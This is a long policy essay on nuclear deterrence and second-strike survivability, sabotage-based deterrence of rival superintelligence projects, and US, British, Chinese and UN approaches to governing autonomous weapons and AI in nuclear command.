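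Submarines ought to make it easy to tell whether a state wants only to deter its rival or also to disarm it. Submarine-launched missiles are poor weapons against other submarines, so two states that relied on them could each build as many as they liked without threatening the other's deterrent. A state could show that it did not intend to attack its rival's deterrent by not developing ways to hunt missile submarines. But Jervis argues that this restraint is difficult because navies study submarine hunting partly to find out how safe their own boats are, and they need it to protect merchant ships in a conventional war. Schelling advised searching hard for a way to detect submarines while hoping that none existed.

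Jervis also questions the bargaining advantage that Kroenig attributes to superiority. He accepts that superiority can matter simply because people believe it does, but it works best when both sides acknowledge it. If the weaker side convinces the stronger side that it sees no meaningful difference between their arsenals, superiority makes the weaker side no more likely to back down, and the stronger side cannot safely stand firm.

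Two states can escape the security dilemma by restraint only if both are content with what they have, and this limit to the theory favours the other school. In the 1930s, Britain and France thought defence had the advantage and chose a relaxed military posture that posed little danger to Germany. Jervis observes that this would have let all three feel secure if Germany had been satisfied with the status quo, but Germany was looking for a way to overturn it.

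### How many missiles have to survive

A simple calculation shows how differently the two sides can view the same lead. Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker would destroy each missile independently with probability p. On average, 100 × (1 − p) missiles survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. The last two columns of the table add a missile defence that stops 70 percent of the survivors.

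| Chance of destroying each missile | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Average number that get past the defence | Chance that none gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | under 0.01% | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the defender's 100 missiles, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of facing retaliation from at least one. Few governments would take that risk if the missile were aimed at a large city. But the defender can launch 100 missiles if it fires first and only about one if it waits and is attacked. It therefore has strong reasons to fire first, even though the attacker has strong reasons not to attack.

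The missile defence makes the attack more tempting but not safe, since the attacker still has about a one in four chance of losing a city. The attacker can now expect 30 warheads to arrive if its rival launches all hundred missiles first, and an average of 0.3 if it strikes first itself. The real gap would probably be wider, because a defence with a limited number of interceptors should do better against one surviving missile than against a hundred at once.

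The least realistic assumption is that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker would probably look for all of them with the same satellites and the same software, so a decoy that worked against the system once might work everywhere. Suppose that nine times in ten the attack destroys every missile, and one time in ten a shared fault gives each missile a 10 percent chance of surviving, so that about ten survive. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that none survives rises from 37 to 90 percent.

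The defence can have shared faults too. If it stops every warhead seven times in ten and none the other three times, there is a 97 percent chance that no warhead arrives and a 3 percent chance that about ten do. The average is still 0.3 warheads.

Correlated failures therefore make complete success more likely and failure much worse. An adviser could truthfully tell a president that an attack had a 97 percent chance of avoiding retaliation, if the estimate of the shared faults was right, but no test short of war would show whether the estimate was right. This uncertainty may restrain the attacker, but it does little to calm the defender, whose planners must consider that the attack might work.

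The defender has a shared weakness of its own, since all its missiles depend on the same few leaders and communication links.

### What the weaker side can do

Building more missiles is the obvious response, and it can work. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If the state has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling concluded that a treaty with a high ceiling on missiles might be more stable than one with a low ceiling, because only cheating on a huge scale would matter. In the mobile-missile example, a second hundred missiles would cut the chance that none survives from 37 to 13 percent.

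A build-up can therefore improve crisis stability while weakening arms-race stability. It also takes years, costs a lot, and gives the rival more missiles to worry about.

Launch on warning is quicker and cheaper than making forces better able to survive an attack, but it means a false alarm could start a war. In his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed. Forces can wait only if they can survive an attack, and a rival's lead in counterforce weapons takes away that ability.

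Launch on warning still requires a leader who is alive and able to give the order within minutes. A state that doubts its leader could do this can give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch, or automate part of the process. The Soviet Union did some of both with its Perimeter system.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Soviet nuclear command, writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that Soviet engineers devised the Perimeter system in the 1970s so that a sudden strike could not paralyse the arsenal. He says that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, this was an exercise of Perimeter, though it looked like an ordinary test.

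Later accounts give people a larger role. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* draws on the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, one of the men who built Perimeter. In this version, officials had to switch the system on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it tried to contact political and military leaders, and the conditions for retaliation were met only if that failed. Even then it was not fully automatic, which fits the usual view that local commanders received launch authority. The journalist David Hoffman told ABC News that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic system, known as Dead Hand, and rejected it.

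These accounts agree more on Perimeter's purpose than on how it worked. Yarynich's account of the mechanism deserves more weight because he helped build the system, though Soviet secrecy makes any account hard to check. His account also suggests that Perimeter could have had a calming effect. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait to find out whether the radar had picked up missiles or a flock of geese. But the United States did not know that Perimeter existed, so the system could not deter an American attack. If its sensors or communications had failed in a crisis, American leaders would not have understood what was happening.

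By 1984, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and was not behind the United States by any simple count. Its weak point was its leadership, which a few accurate missiles might have killed. A state with an enormous arsenal can still fear for its second strike if its rival can stop the launch order from getting through.

Horowitz argues that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. Automated systems can act faster and operate longer, but they are somewhat less reliable. A state with secure submarines has little need to accept that trade-off, while one that expects to lose its leaders or launchers in the first minutes of a war may think an unreliable system is better than none. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States to use such systems. He also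 sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers as a possible sign of the same pressure, since Russia considers its conventional forces inferior to America's.

If he is right, American superiority could cause the automation that American officials most want to prevent. The evidence is still thin, and Horowitz calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help answer. He also gives reasons for doubt. Militaries test their equipment and want it to work, and leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. Some automation might help, since an uncrewed vessel that can stay at sea for months could make a small arsenal harder to destroy.

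Regime type also complicates the prediction. An autocrat who distrusts his officers may want machines that cannot disobey him, even if his second-strike forces are secure. Some of the countries that Horowitz expects to feel vulnerable are also among the most authoritarian, so it will be hard to tell whether they are automating because they feel vulnerable or because their leaders distrust their officers.

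### Leads that did not last

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, though it may have discouraged more aggressive action.

The loss of the American atomic monopoly led to an argument in Washington over whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb. Jervis uses the dispute to show how a state's sense of its vulnerability shapes its choices. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could safely tolerate even a Soviet lead. Supporters warned that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman sided with the supporters in January 1950. The United States tested a thermonuclear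 device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some thermonuclear fuel nine months later.

In the 1970s, an American technological lead ended up making the United States less secure. In 1970 the United States became the first country to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to separate targets. It put three on each Minuteman missile as a cheap way to add warheads and overwhelm Soviet defences. The Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade with larger missiles, one type of which could carry ten warheads. American strategists then began to worry that a Soviet strike could destroy their own missiles in their silos.

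Schelling's arithmetic shows how adding warheads to each missile can make equal forces reward a first strike that they had previously discouraged. In his example, two states each have 1,000 silo-based missiles, and each warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, a state that fires everything destroys about 500 of its rival's missiles and has none left. With ten warheads per missile, it can aim two at each silo by firing only 200 missiles, which leaves it with 800 and its rival with about 250. Each state also knows that the other can do the same calculation.

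Jervis warned in 1978 that reliance on land-based missiles with MIRVs could bring back the dangers of the 1950s, when both sides had vulnerable bombers. He distinguished MIRVs from earlier multiple warheads, which helped a retaliating state get past city defences but did not threaten many silos because they could not be aimed at separate targets. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRVs, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences. The danger was limited because American submarines could still have retaliated after the loss of every silo.

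Supporters of superiority reply that rivals arm anyway. The Soviet bomb project began during the Second World War, before anyone had shown that a bomb would work. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union overtook it within a few years and kept building. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets kept building whether or not the Americans did. If rivals do not respond to restraint with restraint, a state that gives up its lead only weakens itself.

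The reply has some force, but these cases are less clear than they look. Stalin already had a bomb project, but he gave it far more money and people within weeks of Hiroshima. The American pause in the late 1960s applied to missiles, while the number of warheads on them was about to multiply, so Soviet planners did not see a rival that had stopped expanding its arsenal. The record fits a mixture of fear and ambition, and nobody has found a good way to separate the two.

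Even if the reply is right about arms races, it does not answer the argument about crises. A state that built its missiles purely out of ambition still has to decide whether to fire them when it thinks it is about to lose them, and its threshold for firing depends on how vulnerable they are. Superiority might therefore greatly affect how quickly a rival would fire, even if it has little effect on how much the rival builds.

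### Bids for dominance in AI

A state's lead in AI might frighten its rivals before the lead produces any new weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of such a system, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

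In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole possession of superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons good enough to undo its rivals' nuclear deterrents. American promises to use such power peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. They think the most plausible route to this kind of lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. Rivals could interfere because the largest data centres are hard to bury, given their size and heat, many laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.

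In Ellsberg's formula, a rival's progress towards superintelligence raises L0, the loss expected from peace. If leaders expect peace to end in complete domination by the rival, L0 may exceed L1, and they would then prefer to strike even if they were certain that the rival would never attack them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. MAIM is partly an attempt to direct the same motive towards sabotage, which would start with mild interference and escalate if the rival continued.

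Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the premise that one state could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI seemed only months apart. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford identifies the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination as one of the plan's main premises. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough once AI systems do the research themselves, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that this won't happen. Their answer is reasonable as far as it goes, because a preventive attack requires only that a rival's leaders believe the lead would be decisive.

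Timing is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the plan's supporters admit. A state that sees too little may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. They propose inspections of data centres and talks about which activities would provoke sabotage.

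Critics also dispute whether the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the plan never reaches an equilibrium, a position neither side would want to leave, and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a determined rival, and that racing towards superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM.

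The danger probably comes from the AI race itself. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman conclude, in a game-theory paper described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, that a race would raise the risk of war between great powers. But sabotage is an awkward remedy. Stable nuclear deterrence rests on forces that are safe from attack, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Sabotage is also worth doing only before the rival finishes, so a government unsure how close its rival is would have reason to move first, for fear of acting too late.

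## The case for national rules and voluntary standards

Armed forces are already buying weapons that run on trained models, and somebody has to decide which are fit to use. Many officials think each state should decide for itself. Its own engineers know how its systems work, and few governments would show that to a foreign inspector. Its commanders want reliable weapons because an unreliable drone could attack its own side. A defence ministry can also issue a rule within months, while a treaty needs the agreement of rivals who may not want one. People who hold this view usually support voluntary international standards too, because these spread good practice and leave each government in charge of its own forces.

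Horowitz, who worked on the current American rules as a Pentagon official, describes a weakness in relying on militaries' self-interest. Early in the life of a technology, people often overestimate how well it works and stop looking for errors, though later they may trust it too little. In the early phase, a military that wants a reliable weapon can wrongly believe it has one. National rules therefore need tests and reviews that can show when a weapon is less reliable than its supporters believe.

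### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The best-known national framework is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), took effect in January of that year.

Suppose the US Navy wants an armed drone boat to patrol a strait in wartime. A trained model will recognise one class of enemy missile boat from camera and radar data, and the drone will attack any such boat in its patrol area without a human approving each attack.

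The Navy would start with the directive's scope and definitions. The directive covers weapons with autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything else that is not a weapon system. It counts a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, but a class of vessel does not. A drone sent after four boats seen leaving port is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone sent after any boat of that class is autonomous.

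The next step is sorting weapons by risk. The Department of Defense exempts some kinds of weapon from review by its most senior officials, so small changes to the drone boat would lead to very different treatment.

| Version of the drone boat | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Carries cameras but no weapons | Outside the directive |
| Attacks only boats that an operator has selected | No senior review |
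| Shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, while an operator can intervene | No senior review |
| Jams enemy radars by itself, without lethal or physical force | No senior review |
| Selects and attacks crewed enemy boats by itself | Senior review before development and again before use |

The Navy would still have to run its ordinary tests and legal checks on an exempt version and record why it considered that version exempt.

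For the last version, three officials would have to approve the project before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff advises them. The officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. They also require a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review. The lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. For this drone, they would presumably ask whether it can tell a missile boat from a fishing boat, and what it does when a crew surrenders.

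Testing and evaluation take place during development. Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, so they might disguise boats, set out decoys or jam the drone's sensors. They also attack its software and look for behaviour that nobody designed into it. They must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly when it does something unexpected.

The second review takes place before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials can no longer rely on plans. They must verify that the safety features are in place, that the lawyers have finished their review, and that trained operators can understand the controls and see what the drone is doing. The Navy must certify that operators have learned the limits of the drone's autonomy, including how an enemy might exploit them. This is partly a precaution against automation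 bias.

Oversight continues once the drone is in use. If engineers retrain its model on new images, testers have to check that the change has not weakened a critical safety feature. If the Navy wants to move the drone to a harbour full of ferries, or give it a new class of target, the project must repeat both senior reviews when the difference is substantial enough.

Operators also need a clear procedure for switching functions off. The department's ethical principles for AI require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area has to break off or ask for instructions. If the enemy has jammed its radio, it can only break off, and its own software has to determine when to do so.

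### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define this phrase. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

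So nobody has to approve each of the drone's attacks. A commander can exercise judgment in advance by deciding to send the drone into a particular strait, for set hours, against one class of boat, with a sound understanding of what it can and cannot recognise. How well this works depends on how much can change between the decision and the attack. Very little may change within an hour in a strait that civilian ships have left, but over a week the ferries may come back.

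The word "appropriate" allows officials to demand closer control in some cases than in others. Defenders see this flexibility as a strength, since the right kind of control over a missile interceptor, which has seconds to act, would be far too loose for a drone over a city. But the directive sets no minimum, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether officials approved too little control. Similarly, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable.

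Congress may make the standard more specific. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft of the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene or take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. The phrase does remain undefined, but a tester can check whether a system meets a rule about records or manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate provisions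 would survive.

### The 2026 rewrite

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on military AI required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update to the 2023 version by early December.

The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for it. It also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy might manipulate weapons into causing friendly fire or killing civilians.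 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also worried about the "compressed" timetable.

One of the main attractions of national rules is that governments can act quickly, but the memorandum shows that an administration able to tighten a directive in 90 days can loosen it just as fast. Supporters reply that the technology changes every few months, and that a rule nobody can revise will soon be irrelevant.

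### British and Chinese approaches

The British Ministry of Defence issued its main rulebook for AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), in November 2024. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares its wording with that of Britain's allies. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", and the policy behind it uses the phrase "meaningful human control". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Under all of these formulas, the amount of control depends on the situation.

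The British and American rules differ in what they cover. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons, and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for applying its ethical principles. The American Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons with autonomous functions, whatever software they use. A program that advises a commander on targets therefore comes under the British rules, but may fall outside the American directive if it is not part of a weapon system. An autonomous weapon that follows fixed rules would come under the American directive, but perhaps not under JSP 936.

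China has published principles for other states to adopt, but no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who approve a weapon and the tests it must pass. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage. A paper it submitted to UN talks in 2018 defined lethal autonomous weapons very narrowly. A weapon qualifies only if it cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and develop beyond what people expect. The drone boat would not qualify, because its operators can recall it.

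It is hard to know how China's own weapons compare with these principles. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a Brookings Institution analysis which found that outsiders could not tell with high confidence whether China had fielded more autonomous weapons, or how mature they were. An American planner can learn little about these weapons from the position papers alone.

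### Human control of nuclear decisions

Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for nuclear weapons. American policy on that subject is spread over several documents, and most of them are promises that a later administration can withdraw. They include the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden–Xi statement, and a working paper that the United States, Britain and France wrote for the 2022 NPT review conference. Horowitz cites the working paper as an example of nuclear-armed states ruling out AI in key nuclear decisions.

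The Biden administration went further in October 2024, when its guidance on AI in national security forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The June 2026 memorandum cancelled Biden's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex that might.

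In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that human beings must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision was unaffected by the cancellation of Biden's guidance, but it is a statement of policy and does not prohibit any particular system.

The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. As Liang notes, the draft leaves out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons. It is also narrower than the Biden guidance, which covered actions that inform the president. The Senate text would allow software to alert the president to an attack under way and recommend a response, as long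 as the president made the decision.

### Voluntary international standards

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on the last day of a summit in The Hague in February 2023. It is a legally non-binding call for governments to adopt at home much of what Directive 3000.09 requires: legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, training that guards against automation bias, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Grantland and colleagues highlight the provision that a country's own defence personnel should be able to audit the data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI.

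The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. The United States dropped that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023, so endorsing the declaration does not commit a state to anything on nuclear weapons.

Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and India have not. Horowitz regards it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals' conduct clearer without limiting their forces. It can make conduct clearer among its endorsers, but most are American allies or partners who have little reason to fear one another's weapons.

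The Hague meeting was the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series intended to bring in a wider group. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported the meeting's general call to action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which included human control over nuclear decisions. A similar number of states endorsed it, but China did not.

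At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its document, "Pathways to Action". China and the United States did not sign. Grantland and colleagues see the American refusal as a turn away from multilateral diplomacy. They cite the complaint in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promote "burdensome" regulations.

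The drop in signatures shows that governments will refuse even an unenforceable commitment, but because the three documents differ, it does not measure a loss of support for any one set of rules. Supporters of voluntary standards can point out that the 2023 declaration still has its endorsers and shared habits in training and testing take years to spread. But it is hard to name a weapon that any government changed or cancelled because of these texts.

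### Where national rules could fail

Some of the definitions fit current AI badly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. Suppose the Navy replaces the autonomous drone with software that ranks 80 possible targets, and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each one. The weapons that strike them are semi-autonomous, so no senior review takes place. Yet the officer may exercise less judgment than a commander who carefully chose the drone's patrol area.

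Defenders reply that the directive classifies a weapon by what it does, not by the kind of software inside it, so a framework from 2012 still applies to trained models. According to LawAI, Congress has also required a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The act creates a committee of senior officials to write policy for advanced AI, and DefenseScoop (2025) reports that this policy will cover systems more advanced than any that exist today.

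The limits on the directive's scope are partly deliberate. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz explains that cyber systems are exempt because other policies already govern them. The exemption for unarmed surveillance systems is harder to justify. An unarmed drone that follows missile submarines could alarm a nuclear rival far more than an armed boat in a strait, but the directive doesn't cover it. Even when a weapon does go to senior review, none of the listed checks concerns how a nuclear rival might react to it, so the procedure is much better suited to preventing malfunctions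 than to protecting strategic stability.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) observes that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had granted waivers. A lack of such proposals would fit a cautious military, but the use of waivers would suggest that the safeguard had never worked.

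Defenders of the waiver can point out that it applies only to the senior reviews and leaves the separate requirements for testing, training and legal review in force. A country at war may also need a new defence within weeks. But commanders are most tempted to trust an untried weapon when the need is urgent, and the waiver clause sets no deadline for the postponed review.

The public also cannot check how the reviews turn out. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department has a good reason for secrecy, because a list of what testers found wrong with the drone boat would help an enemy defeat it. American law requires the department to notify the defence committees of Congress when it changes the directive, and to report to Congress each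 year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These requirements give elected officials some oversight, but planners in Beijing and Moscow, who can read the directive, still have no way of knowing whether the Pentagon follows it.

The Arms Control Association questions the purpose of the procedure. It acknowledges that the 2023 version tightened some requirements, but argues that the new version also made autonomous weapons easier to develop by clarifying the path to approval. Supporters of national rules do not see this as a problem, since they want a procedure that rejects bad weapons without blocking good ones.

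Dependence on private suppliers is a newer difficulty. Grantland and colleagues report that the US military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. The June memorandum then required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

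The administration argues that decisions about force belong to an elected government and its commanders, and that a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. Critics can answer that a company's conditions provide an extra check when official rules are vague. But that check is unreliable, because a company can change its terms or lose the contract to a less scrupulous competitor.

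The memorandum also forbids suppliers from making material changes to such systems without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could update the drone boat's model and leave the Navy with a different weapon from the one its officials had approved. But to approve an update safely, officials must know how it changes the boat's behaviour, and testers may have to repeat much of their work each time. The Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

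## The case for binding international law

National rules leave each government to judge its own weapons. Supporters of binding international law want treaties instead. They argue that other people have to live with the results of those judgments, and that a government can drop a rule or a pledge as soon as a rival seems to be gaining on it. Supporters include UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross, most states without nuclear weapons, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups launched in 2013. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

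### Who gets a say

A nuclear war between two states would harm many others. Fallout would cross borders, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests on other continents. Non-nuclear states argue that, since they would have no part in the decision to start such a war, they should at least help write the rules. Zimbabwe (2025) said it supported a UN resolution on AI and nuclear command because nuclear weapons must stay under "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminate them. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the states that tabled the draft resolution. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have first-hand experience of nuclear explosions, because the Soviet Union tested its bombs in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested theirs on islands that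 now belong to Kiribati.

Russia holds that the discussion belongs mainly to the states that have nuclear weapons, because it involves extremely sensitive matters. Those states know far more about their own command systems than a state without nuclear weapons, such as Kiribati, and a rule written without them might be impossible to apply. That is a reason to include them in the negotiations, but it doesn't justify leaving everyone else out. Australia, which voted for the resolution, took roughly this view, saying that nuclear-armed states are ultimately responsible for managing the risks and have to be part of any future talks.

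The other main argument is that a treaty holds up better under competition than a voluntary promise. Suppose two rivals have each promised that a person will approve every attack by their drones. If one comes to believe that the other is about to remove this step to gain speed, it may see its own promise as a disadvantage, and nothing prevents it from quietly doing the same. A treaty is harder to break because legislatures have usually ratified it, a state that wants to leave has to give notice, and other members can complain in public. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes the two countries' refusals to sign the voluntary text at the February 2026 summit in Spain, which fit the view that voluntary standards are weak. The argument is strongest when both rivals have joined the treaty, since a member facing a non-member is still under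 the same competitive pressure.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would ban some of them and regulate the rest. The Red Cross's influential proposal of May 2021 would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit the targets, duration, area of operation and scale of force of all others. Users would have to keep these weapons away from civilians, supervise them and be able to switch them off. In July 2023 Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, and to regulate all others.

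The treaty proposed by the Red Cross would ban some versions of the US Navy's hypothetical drone boat and restrict others. It would ban a boat whose model kept learning at sea, so that nobody could predict what it would attack after a month, and a boat that used its camera to find and shoot individual sailors. It would allow a boat that attacked only enemy missile boats, even though this would kill their crews. However, the Navy could not send that boat into a strait full of ferries, and a supervisor would have to be able to stop it. An enemy could prevent the supervisor from stopping it by jamming the radio.

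Supporters see the prohibitions as a treaty's main advantage over national rules such as Directive 3000.09, because they would set a minimum standard that no official could waive. But predictability is a matter of degree. Any trained model will sometimes behave in ways its makers did not expect, so negotiators would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow. Governments would also have an incentive to classify their weapons as regulated rather than prohibited.

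Like the American directive, the design covers only weapons, so it leaves out software that tracks submarines or advises a president. Mexico and its partners therefore raised nuclear command separately in the General Assembly.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not legally binding, so this one is at most a step towards law.

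The first three of the preamble's nine paragraphs link the subject to disarmament. They reaffirm that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them, recall a 1978 appeal for proposals to prevent nuclear war, and call for measures to reduce the risk in the meantime, though not as a substitute for disarmament. The fourth notes that states are building AI into weapons and into systems that support military operations.

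The fifth and sixth paragraphs describe the dangers of AI-driven decision-making in nuclear command. It could weaken human control, distort the information on which leaders act and leave them less time, especially to decide whether to launch. Malfunctions, intruders and biased training data could also produce misleading outputs, including hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that some AI models generate. These problems could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

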